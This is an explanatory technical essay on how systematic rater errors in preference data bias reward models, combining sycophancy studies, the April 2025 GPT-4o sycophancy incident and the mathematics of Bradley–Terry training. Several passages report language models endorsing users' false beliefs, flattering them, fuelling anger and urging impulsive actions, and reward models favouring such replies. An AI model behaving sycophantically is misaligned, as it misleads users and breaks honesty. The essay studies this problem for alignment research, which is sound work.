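The 39% figure for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of crowdworkers' choices, cannot be a random flip rate. If 39% of the labels were random flips, no model could predict more than 61% of them, yet a 52-billion-parameter reward model predicts about 72%. Some of the flagged labels must therefore be predictable from the answers, or not be errors. Pan and colleagues also use ratings of single answers, so an answer that was chosen over a worse one may look mislabelled when rated on its own. An error-detection program like theirs also can't be expected to find an error that most raters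 share, because a model trained on their labels will tend to make the same error.

### Which features of an answer win votes

The first evidence that rater error is systematic came from the behaviour of trained language models. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and co-authors gave models multiple-choice questions on politics, philosophy and language research, each preceded by a self-introduction that revealed the user's view. The models tended to pick the answer that matched that view, and larger models did so more, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary. Researchers call this sycophancy, the endorsement of a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Perez and his co-authors suspected that human feedback was partly responsible, but testing models cannot show what raters reward.

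In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied raters' choices directly, sampling 15,000 comparisons from the part of HH-RLHF in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, concise or authoritative, or closer to the beliefs the user had stated or implied. Each feature was +1, 0 or −1, and a logistic regression predicted the raters' choice from a weighted sum of these features.

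This regression is the linear reward model with human-readable features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, almost as many as the 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset, so these features capture most of what the larger model could predict.

With every other feature equal, the strongest features raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to as much as about 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

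Six points correspond to a weight of about 0.24 on the scale of reward differences. A bias of that size reverses only close contests, in which error-free raters would choose the better answer less than 56% of the time. If they would choose it 80% of the time, the bias would lower that share to about 76%.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the regression on six subsets of the data and again with individual features left out. Agreement remained among the strongest predictors of the raters' choices each time, but an authoritative tone was a stronger one in some versions. They told GPT-4 that authoritative answers are confident or forceful and may lack nuance. Confidence helps readers only when the answer is right and otherwise misleads them, so a preference for a confident style may be another systematic error.

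The regression probably overstates the weight on agreement. Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with the user is often the more accurate one. The regression controls for accuracy only as well as GPT-4 judged truthfulness. Where GPT-4 missed a difference in accuracy that the raters noticed, the regression would attribute part of that difference's effect to agreement.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using claims known to be false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by their plausibility to the language model Claude 2. For each, they prepared three replies to a user who believed it: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement. The endorsement was the one that a reward model scored highest among 4,096 attempts.

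The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a reply endorsing a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in 45% of cases. The falsehood is the same in both comparisons, so much of the 95% must reflect a preference for fuller, better-written replies. Pan and colleagues mention a related fault in language models used as judges, which often favour wordy answers that are factually wrong.

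Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections to endorsements of misconceptions, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. The endorsements were the most persuasive of thousands, which made the test harsh. But it was lenient in that the raters did not hold the false beliefs themselves, and a person who does may find a correction less welcome.

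Collecting more votes per pair helps only on the easier questions, where each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of five independent raters errs with probability 0.3, the majority errs 16% of the time. If each errs with probability 0.6, because the question is hard and the false answer is persuasive, the majority errs 68% of the time, more often than a single rater would.

### Agreement when the user is right and when the user is wrong

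Suppose users are right in 80% of prompts, and raters care only about correctness and never err. When only one of two answers agrees with the user, these raters choose it 80% of the time. A simple count of their choices would make them appear to strongly prefer flattery. Finding rater error requires separating cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did this for three datasets. A language model labelled each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported or one of several other types. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgments matched human labels on about 92% of 299 test items and 93% of a further 99.

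The three datasets record the choices of different groups of people. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the prompts. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues split into pairs.

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, with the chosen and rejected answers equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When ties are excluded, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

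These margins include appropriate agreement. Splitting them by the type of claim gives a less tidy result:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
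| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A positive number means that raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF crowdworkers mostly behaved as one would hope, favoring the more agreeable answer by a wide margin on valid factual claims and a narrow one on invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena voters did the reverse, and their margin was widest where the user was in the wrong. In Community Alignment, raters chose the more agreeable answer slightly less often on invalid moral claims, and 7.7 points less often on unsupported claims users made about themselves.

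The stakes of the conversation also had opposite effects in the two datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes prompts to 16.3 on high-stakes prompts, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and teach it to models. But the result for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is large, and it is the clearest sign of a directional error in these data. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, however, the margins do not hold other features constant, so a challenging answer may have lost because it was rude or badly written. The answers in an Arena pair also usually come from two different models, which can differ in many ways besides agreeableness.

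No single number can describe rater bias, because the shift δ = P̃ − P* depends on who rates, in what role, and on which prompts, and even its sign can change from one dataset to another. A reward model can also be biased when every label is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the labels in a dataset full of valid claims may favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to associate agreement with reward in general.

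### GPT-4o in April 2025

Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF are research datasets, but a commercial product also had a problem with user feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

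In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, parts of which are quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. *OpenAI GPT-4o sycophancy incident traced to user-feedback reward signal* (2026), a set of research notes, paraphrases OpenAI as adding that the primary signal had been limiting sycophancy and that user feedback favoured more agreeable answers.

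A small calculation shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 points lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 points higher. With weights of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on thumbs, the flattering answer is 0.2 points behind. With equal weights, it is 0.1 points ahead, although neither signal has changed.

Users who give thumbs ratings are judging answers to their own beliefs, whereas the crowdworkers who made the HH-RLHF comparisons judged answers to somebody else's claim or an imagined one. Users may also be poor at noticing flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

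The same feedback also helped the update pass its final checks. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, reports that some of OpenAI's testers found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because of good results in A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to two versions. If users reward agreement, they will do so in an A/B test too, so the test cannot reveal a bias it shares with the training signal. The offline evaluations also did not detect the problem, and testers had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy.

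OpenAI diagnosed the problem after the event rather than through a controlled experiment, and it described several changes acting together. Its account supports the claim that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers strongly enough to matter in a product. The account does not give the size of the effect, and it concerns users' ratings of single answers, which may differ from paid raters' comparisons.

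### Errors that depend on the rater's condition

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that systematic error could come from raters' condition while they work, as well as from features of the answers such as agreement and tone. Some annotators spend long shifts on distressing material, and the companies they work for may move them between safety labelling and preference comparisons. A strained rater might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and intense emotional validation.

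In their formulation, each state s of a rater has its own choice probability, and the training loss uses the average over states. For example, suppose rested raters choose the accurate answer in our pair 80% of the time and strained raters choose it 50% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, the average falls from 0.8 to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

The paper separates this shift from a second effect, correlation between raters who work under the same conditions. Correlation makes the average less precise without moving it. With 1,000 labels and a correlation of 0.01 between any two of them, the average is about as precise as one from 91 independent labels. The shift remains even if raters' states are independent, as long as strained states are common.

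The paper presents all this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Its evidence for strain among annotators comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it acknowledges that there is less direct evidence about people who compare answers. The proposed signature, "survival level emotional authenticity", has not yet been validated as a measure. Testing the idea directly would require records of what raters had seen, how long they had worked and when they took breaks. Public datasets often include timestamps but seldom these records, and they don't reliably include identifiers for individual raters.

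### Sycophancy from other sources

Sycophantic behaviour in a finished language model is weak evidence about raters, because other parts of its training can produce it. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contributed to it. Some forms then increased during reinforcement learning. The raters' labels did not strongly penalise sycophancy, because training on them would otherwise have removed it.

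By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues had the same reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers, its choices became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. In another test, they gave it 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, which raters had also struggled with, about 75% of its choices still endorsed the falsehood, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always picks a truthful answer when one is available.

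That reward model was trained partly on AI judgements, which supplied the harmlessness labels. AI judges can introduce a systematic bias of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model against grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with the values emphasised produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. When the values were picked at random, the effects went in both directions.

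A model can become more sycophantic after its training ends. In tests of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This increase occurred without any new rater feedback, so measuring sycophancy in the deployed model would overstate the bias in its preference labels.

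## How systematic label errors move the limit point

In the earlier example of one accurate and one agreeable answer, the raters' preference for agreement produced a gradient bias of 0.3φ. This bias follows from a general rule that takes one line of algebra to derive. The rule gives the linear reward model's new limit point exactly in simple cases and approximately in others.

### The gradient bias

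Write the raters' choice probabilities as P̃ = P* + δ. The average gradient on their labels is then

E[(σ(Δ_θ) − P̃)∇Δ_θ] = E[(σ(Δ_θ) − P*)∇Δ_θ] − E[δ∇Δ_θ].

The left side is ∇L̃(θ), the gradient of the training loss. The first term on the right is ∇L*(θ), the gradient of the intended loss. The gradient bias is the difference between them:

b(θ) = −E[δ∇Δ_θ].

On the earlier pair, raters chose the accurate answer 50% of the time instead of 80%, so δ = −0.3 and the bias is 0.3φ.

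SGD on these labels is unbiased for the training loss and keeps its usual convergence rate. It is biased only for the intended loss.

In the linear reward model, ∇Δ_θ is φ, which does not depend on the weights, so the bias is the constant vector −E[δφ]. In Ajalloeian and Stich's terms, this bias is purely additive (m = 0, ζ² = ‖E[δφ]‖²), so it leaves an error floor. In a neural network, ∇Δ_θ changes during training and the bias changes with it, but the bias need not shrink as the intended gradient does.

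Some consistent errors cancel because E[δφ] is an average over pairs. Suppose raters choose the first answer shown 5 percentage points too often. If the developer randomises the order, each pair appears as φ and as −φ equally often, with δ = 0.05 both times, so E[δφ] = 0 and the limit point does not move. A preference for agreeable answers cannot cancel in this way, because swapping the two answers reverses the sign of both δ and φ and leaves their product unchanged.

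### The first-order shift

Let θ* be the minimiser of the intended loss and θ̃ the limit point of SGD on the collected labels. The training gradient is zero at θ̃, so the intended gradient there must equal E[δφ]. If θ̃ is close to θ*, the intended gradient grows roughly in proportion to the distance between them:

∇L*(θ̃) ≈ H(θ̃ − θ*),

where H is the Hessian of the intended loss at θ*. Setting the right side equal to E[δφ] and solving gives the first-order shift,

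θ̃ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹E[δφ].

With a single weight, the shift is the bias divided by the curvature, the same rule that gave the shift of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 in the minimum of the quadratic loss. With several weights, multiplying by the inverse matrix H⁻¹ also separates overlapping features. For example, if agreeable answers tend to be long, E[δφ] has a component along length even when raters don't care about length. Multiplying by H⁻¹ removes that component, provided that some pairs differ in length and agreement independently.

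A large network's loss is flat in some directions, so H has no inverse and the formula describes only the directions that the data determine. If the network can fit every pair separately, the calculation is simpler. The score difference on a pair moves from the log odds of P* to the log odds of P̃, a change of about δ/(P*(1 − P*)) for small δ.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which strained raters supply a fifth of the labels and favour one answer by an extra 15 percentage points. They chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. The average choice probability rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53, and the score difference rises by 0.12. The same 0.03 increase has a larger effect when one answer is already strongly preferred, with a rise from 0.90 to 0.93 increasing the score difference by 0.39.

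### White's theorem on misspecified models

Fitting a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss is a case of maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The classical theory assumes that the true distribution of the data belongs to the family being fitted. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, examined whether the estimate still converges when this assumption fails, and whether its limit is meaningful.

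Under suitable conditions, the estimate converges to the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the actual one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. White warned that this limit may or may not be the parameter the investigator wanted to know. He credited Berk and Huber with independently raising the question of convergence, and Huber with providing very general conditions for it.

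The formula for the first-order shift uses the same algebra as the standard theory of precision for these estimates. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, expands the gradient around the limit, sets it to zero at the estimate, and solves by multiplying the sampling error of the average gradient by the inverse of the curvature. That error shrinks as the sample grows, but the shift formula replaces it with E[δφ], whose size does not depend on the number of labels.

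White's theorem concerns the gap between the model and the data distribution. Biased raters create another gap, between the data distribution and the developer's intended standard, and a better model does not close it. If the raters consistently follow their own scoring rule, a reward model can reproduce their choices exactly. The model is then correctly specified in White's sense, but its limit point is still wrong for the developer's purpose.

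### Quality and agreement: a worked example

Suppose answers differ only in quality and in agreement with the user's opinion. Each pair has φ = (q, a), where q and a are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Error-free raters choose by quality alone, with weights (1, 0), so they pick the better answer with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The actual raters also favor agreement, with weights (1, 0.5). The agreement weight of 0.5 is about twice the strongest effects that Sharma and colleagues found in crowdworkers' choices.

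These raters pick the better answer with probability σ(1.5) = 0.818 when it is the more agreeable one, so δ is 0.087. The probability falls to σ(0.5) = 0.622 when the better answer is less agreeable, so δ is −0.109.

The exact limit point is (1, 0.5). At those weights, the model's prediction equals P̃ for every pair, so the training gradient is zero. No other weights match P̃ on every pair, because the pairs determine both weights.

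The first-order formula closely approximates the limit point. Averaging over the four kinds of pair gives E[δφ] = (−0.011, 0.098). At the intended weights, σ(1 − σ) is 0.197 for every pair, and since q and a are independent, H is 0.197 times the identity matrix. Dividing E[δφ] by 0.197 gives a shift of (−0.056, 0.496), so the predicted weights are about (0.94, 0.50).

The estimate for quality is slightly low because the logistic function flattens out. The same half point of score adds only 0.087 to the better answer's chances in one kind of pair and takes away 0.109 in the other. On average, then, the better answer wins a little less often, and the linear approximation attributes this to a lower weight on quality. The approximation gets worse as the bias grows:

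| Raters' rule | Limit point | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | (1.00, 0.10) |
| Weights (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0.94, 0.50) |
| Weights (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | (0.59, 1.39) |
| Always the more agreeable answer | None | (−0.18, 2.54) |

Suppose training starts from a reward model with exactly the intended weights. As SGD moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), the training loss falls from 0.593 to 0.569 while the intended loss rises from 0.582 to 0.607. The floor formula ζ²/(2μ) gives the same increase in intended loss, 0.0245, if μ is the local curvature of 0.197.

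The final training loss of 0.569 is lower than 0.582, the best loss any model could achieve on labels from error-free raters. Agreement gives the biased raters a second, consistent reason for their choices, which makes those choices easier to predict.

### When rankings flip and when weights diverge

With weights (1, 0.5), the reward model still scores the better answer higher in every pair. When quality and agreement conflict, the better answer leads by 0.5 instead of 1. The worse answer scores higher only if the weight on agreement exceeds the weight on quality. If raters choose with weights (1, 1.5), the worse answer leads by 0.5 in every pair where quality and agreement conflict, and these make up half of all pairs.

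Ranking accuracy by the intended standard is therefore 100% for any agreement weight between 0 and 1, and 50% for any weight above 1. It drops abruptly because the features take only two values. If q and a were independent normal variables with equal variance, the share of misranked pairs would be arctan(w)/π for raters with weights (1, w). That is 15% at w = 0.5, 25% at w = 1 and 31% at w = 1.5.

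If raters always choose the more agreeable answer, reward-model training has no limit point, because the loss has no minimum at finite weights when choices are perfectly predictable. The quality weight tends to zero because quality no longer helps predict the choices, while the agreement weight grows forever, but slowly. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the average update brings the agreement weight to about 4.6 after 1,000 steps, 6.9 after 10,000 and 9.2 after 100,000.

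As in the Huber example, the weight diverges because the intended gradient never gets large enough to cancel the bias, which here is −0.5 in the agreement direction.

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives the same log-odds rule for any unrestricted scoring function, so the best score difference on a pair is finite unless the raters are unanimous. If raters ignored quality and chose the more agreeable answer 99% of the time, the limit point would be (0, 4.6), with 0 for quality and 4.6, the log-odds of 99%, for agreeableness.

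### Why more labels do not help

In the earlier example, the pair's choice probability should be 0.50 but is 0.53 among the actual raters. A developer who averages n independent labels gets a sampling error of about √(0.25/n), which equals the bias of 0.03 when n = 0.25/0.0009, or about 280 labels.

| Labels on the pair | Sampling error | Bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.058 |
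| 280 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Up to a few hundred labels, collecting more is worth the money because chance is the larger source of error. Beyond 1,000, collecting more gains almost nothing. More labels also make the wrong answer look more certain. With 280 labels, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.53 runs from 0.47 to 0.59, which includes the intended value. With 10,000 labels, the interval narrows to between 0.52 and 0.54 and excludes the intended value.

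Correlation between raters raises the number of labels needed before the bias exceeds the sampling error. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 correlated raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, so the sampling error would shrink to the size of the bias at roughly 5,800 raters instead of 280.

A developer rarely collects hundreds of labels on one pair, but a reward model pools information across pairs, so the same thing happens to its weights. In the worked example, maximum likelihood theory gives the estimated agreement weight a standard error of 2.34/√n after n pairs. The standard error equals the bias of 0.5 at 22 pairs. At 10,000 pairs it is 0.023, and the estimate will almost always lie between 0.45 and 0.55, far from the intended value of 0.

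When the model is misspecified, the standard formula gives the wrong precision. Statisticians correct it with the sandwich estimator, which places the variance of the gradient between two copies of the inverse curvature. This corrects the standard error but does not change the limit point. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) objects to routine use of the estimator because, if the model is seriously wrong, it may give an accurate variance for a parameter that is meaningless except as a description of the data.

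The content of the extra labels matters more than their number. If error-free raters supplied half of all labels in the worked example, δ would halve on every pair and the limit point would move to about (0.99, 0.25).

Adding pairs on which the bias has no effect is much less useful. Suppose the developer adds so many pairs of equally agreeable answers that only a tenth of all pairs differ in agreement. The agreement component of E[δφ] and the curvature in that direction both fall by a factor of ten, so their ratio stays the same. The limit point is still (1, 0.5), though SGD needs about ten times as many steps to learn the agreement weight. The average intended loss is lower only because a smaller share of the pairs differ in agreement.

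### When the reward model cannot match the raters

So far the reward model could reproduce every choice probability. Now suppose it has a weight only on quality, not on agreement, while the raters still use weights of 1 on quality and 0.5 on agreement. The model must then give the same prediction for pairs in which the better answer wins 81.8% of the time and pairs in which it wins 62.2% of the time. Its best prediction is the average, 72.0%, which corresponds to a quality weight of 0.94.

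This simpler model fits the raters' labels worse than the model that uses both features, with a training loss of 0.593 instead of 0.569. But it does much better by the intended standard, with an intended loss only 0.0003 above the minimum, compared with 0.0245 for the model that uses agreement.

It is tempting to conclude that a reward model should be kept ignorant of whatever biases its raters, but the good result depends on the independence of quality and agreement. In real data they are often related, since users are often right. If we change how often the better answer is also the more agreeable one and keep the raters the same, the limit points become:

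| Pairs in which the better answer is also more agreeable | Weight on quality, agreement unseen | Weights, agreement seen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | (1, 0.5) |
| 50% | 0.94 | (1, 0.5) |
| 80% | 1.26 | (1, 0.5) |

The model without the agreement feature attributes part of agreement's effect on the votes to quality, which makes its weight on quality too high or too low. The size of this error depends on which pairs the developer showed to the raters. The model with both features has the same limit point in all three rows.

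*Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) uses this constancy to define well-specification for regression in general. A fitted parameter is well specified if its target does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. Otherwise, it is a compromise among values that differ across regions of the input space. Their earlier paper on linear regression, *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014), points out that when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, the estimated slope varies from one random sample of inputs to the next even if the responses contain no noise. Likewise, two developers who train a misspecified reward model on different samples of pairs could get different results even if their raters are perfectly consistent.

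Hiding the agreement feature also fails if another feature can serve as a proxy for it. Suppose the model's inputs are quality and enthusiasm of tone, and the more agreeable answer is also the more enthusiastic one in 90% of pairs, regardless of quality. The limit point then has a weight of 0.98 on quality and 0.40 on tone. Raters don't care about tone, but training has shifted most of their preference for agreement onto it.

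The choice of pairs can change the limit point even when the model has every feature as input. If the better answer were the more agreeable one in every pair, the data would determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 1.5. SGD starting from zero would split that sum equally and converge to (0.75, 0.75). With error-free raters, it would converge to (0.5, 0.5) on the same pairs, an instance of the risk that Bhattacharjee and colleagues noted in datasets full of valid claims.

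### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version of these results in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over compared pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the raters' choice probability and the model's. Each pair's weight is proportional to how often it appears in the data. If the model can bring every divergence to zero, the weights don't affect the limit. Otherwise, training favors accuracy on common pairs over accuracy on rare ones.

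When agreement is not an input to the reward model and the features are independent, the smallest average divergence is 0.024. This equals the difference between the model's lowest possible training loss, 0.593, and the 0.569 that would be possible if the prediction for each pair could be set separately. Mohri and Zhong call this difference a minimisability gap and show that it is zero if the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward function that the reward model can represent.

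If raters' preferences form a cycle, the gap is positive for a reward model of any size. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the three answers equal scores. If the developer never asks raters to compare C with A, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and scores A 1.69 above C. It then predicts that raters will choose A over C 84% of the time, but they would actually do so 30% of the time.

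Pukdee and colleagues also state that the Bradley–Terry model always holds if, for a given prompt, the data-generating process draws the preferred and rejected answers independently. They warn that it may fail if someone writes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely linked.

The researchers tested the effect of misspecification on artificial data with 16 items and a small neural network. In one condition, the choice probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, they altered the probabilities so that no set of scores could reproduce them, but the best-fitting scores stayed the same.

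| Comparisons | Error in predicted probability, model correct | Error in predicted probability, model misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The learned scores approached the same target in both conditions, with a final error of 0.098 in the first and 0.073 in the second. The network in the misspecified condition therefore came about as close to the right limit as the other network, but its predicted choice probabilities were more than twice as far from the true ones.

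Evidence from real preference data is harder to interpret. Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models on the frozen internal representations of an 8-billion-parameter language model, each using 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabelled. Accuracy was 82.2% for the model trained on UltraFeedback, 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% for HH-RLHF.

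The paper attributes part of the difference to how well the training pairs cover the variation that matters in the test pairs. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. This explanation is plausible, but the four datasets also differ in who or what labeled them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the raters.

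### A low loss and a wrong ranking

Developers often care more about which answer scores higher than about exact probabilities, but a nearly optimal loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. Mohri and Zhong prove this for any class of scoring functions in which some pair of answers, such as two near-synonyms, always receives almost equal scores.

Suppose no function in the class can score two such answers more than 0.01 apart, and all raters prefer the first. The best possible loss on the pair is 0.688. A model that gives both answers a score of zero has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 above the best, yet it has not learned to rank them. Mohri and Zhong count this tie as an error. Choosing closer answers can make the largest possible separation as small as one likes, so no bound that holds for every possible dataset can guarantee a small ranking error from a small excess loss.

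Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the ranking error can be arbitrarily high even when the loss is minimised to zero. This is true of the excess over the best achievable loss, but not of the loss itself. The logistic loss is at least 0.693 on any pair where the model disagrees with the label, so an average loss of 0.01 would limit such pairs to about 1.4% of the data. The theorem also describes a worst case in which all the data is on nearly identical answers, for which a wrong ranking usually does little harm.

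Mohri and Zhong address this by requiring a minimum margin between the two scores, which is smaller for answers that are similar in meaning. The margin is meant to make the model rank pairs as the labels do. But in the example where raters use weights (1, 1.5), a reward model that ranked every pair as most of its raters do would prefer the worse answer in half of the pairs.

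## How the bias is learned during training

A limit point is where training would converge if it continued indefinitely on fresh labels. Developers stop much earlier (the *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model was trained for about 320 updates), and some reuse the same labels. Either choice can leave the reward model far from the limit point.

When a loss is convex and has a single minimiser, training that converges reaches the same model whatever path it takes. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper on training with tied preferences, found that models trained from scratch and models continued from earlier training differed in mean accuracy by less than 10⁻⁸ percentage points. A run that stops early may end at a different model, because the result then depends on which features the model has learned so far.

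### The worked example from zero weights

If the linear reward model with quality and agreement as its features starts with both weights at zero, it initially predicts 0.5 for every pair. The average SGD update is then the step size times E[(P̃ − 0.5)φ]. For raters who weight quality at 1 and agreement at 0.5, this expectation is 0.220 for quality and 0.098 for agreement. The agreement weight therefore starts growing 0.44 times as fast as the quality weight. This is close to the final ratio of 0.5, so stopping early makes little difference to the relative size of the bias.

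That calculation codes both features as +1 or −1, but a network may represent them internally on different scales. If it represents agreement as +3 or −3, the gradient for the agreement weight is three times as large, and each unit of weight adds three times as much to the score. Agreement's contribution to the score therefore starts growing nine times as fast as before, at 0.88 compared with 0.22 for quality. The limit of that contribution is still 0.5, which now takes a weight of only 0.167 because the feature is three times as large.

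| Scale of the agreement feature | Initial growth (quality, agreement) | Contributions after 10 steps | Contributions at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22, 0.88 | 0.20, 0.36 | 1, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.22, 0.098 | 0.20, 0.09 | 1, 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.22, 0.024 | 0.20, 0.02 | 1, 0.5 |

These figures use average updates and a step size of 0.1. At a scale of 3, agreement contributes more than quality for the first 24 steps. A developer who stopped training by then would get a reward model that scores the worse answer higher whenever quality and agreement conflict, which happens in half of all pairs. From step 25 on, the model ranks every pair correctly.

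At a scale of 0.5, stopping early helps. After 100 steps, quality contributes 0.84 and agreement only 0.19. The intended loss is then about 0.006 above its minimum, compared with 0.0245 at the limit.

Early stopping can therefore increase or reduce the bias. Developers usually choose a stopping point by watching the loss on held-out labels. If those labels come from the same raters, the expected loss keeps falling to the limit at either scale, so it doesn't show whether further training increases or reduces the bias.

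AdamW changes the speeds because Adam's first update moves every weight by the full step size, however small its gradient is. With minibatches large enough to give each gradient the correct sign, agreement at a scale of 1 would start growing as fast as quality, instead of less than half as fast. At a scale of 3, it would start growing three times as fast, instead of four times.

### Which features a network learns first

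The scale of the features also determines how much each pair changes the weights. The gradient on a pair is (σ(θ·φ) − y)φ, so when the model is equally wrong about two pairs, the pair whose answers have more different representations moves the weights more. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) calls this representation distance bias and proposes a normalisation to correct it. The effect could favour superficial features, because changing the tone or length of a long answer may change its representation much more than correcting one digit.

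In a full network, the features themselves change during training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by SGD to learn simple functions of the data before complicated ones.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a two-layer network trained with SGD learns a shortcut first. The correct label depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small fraction of examples, and the network can use it without combining it with other inputs. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially.

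The shortcut then hinders the network from learning the real rule. When exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the trained network is right on almost all ordinary examples and wrong on almost all exceptions. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for the case where exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. It suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the shortcut.

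Learning to reward agreement slows the learning of quality because the Bradley–Terry gradient is proportional to the prediction error, σ(Δ) − y. If agreement alone gives the chosen answer a lead of 3, the model predicts the choice with probability 0.95, and the size of the error falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The label then moves the quality weight only a tenth as far as it would have at the start. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and co-authors named this effect gradient starvation in 2018. In the linear model, it delays learning but does not change the final weights, provided that the loss has a single minimiser.

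The theorem concerns networks that start from random weights, whereas a reward model starts as a trained language model, which may already represent accuracy in a form that is easy to use. The theorem therefore does not show that reward models learn agreement before accuracy, even though checking whether an answer repeats the user's opinion seems easier than checking whether it is true.

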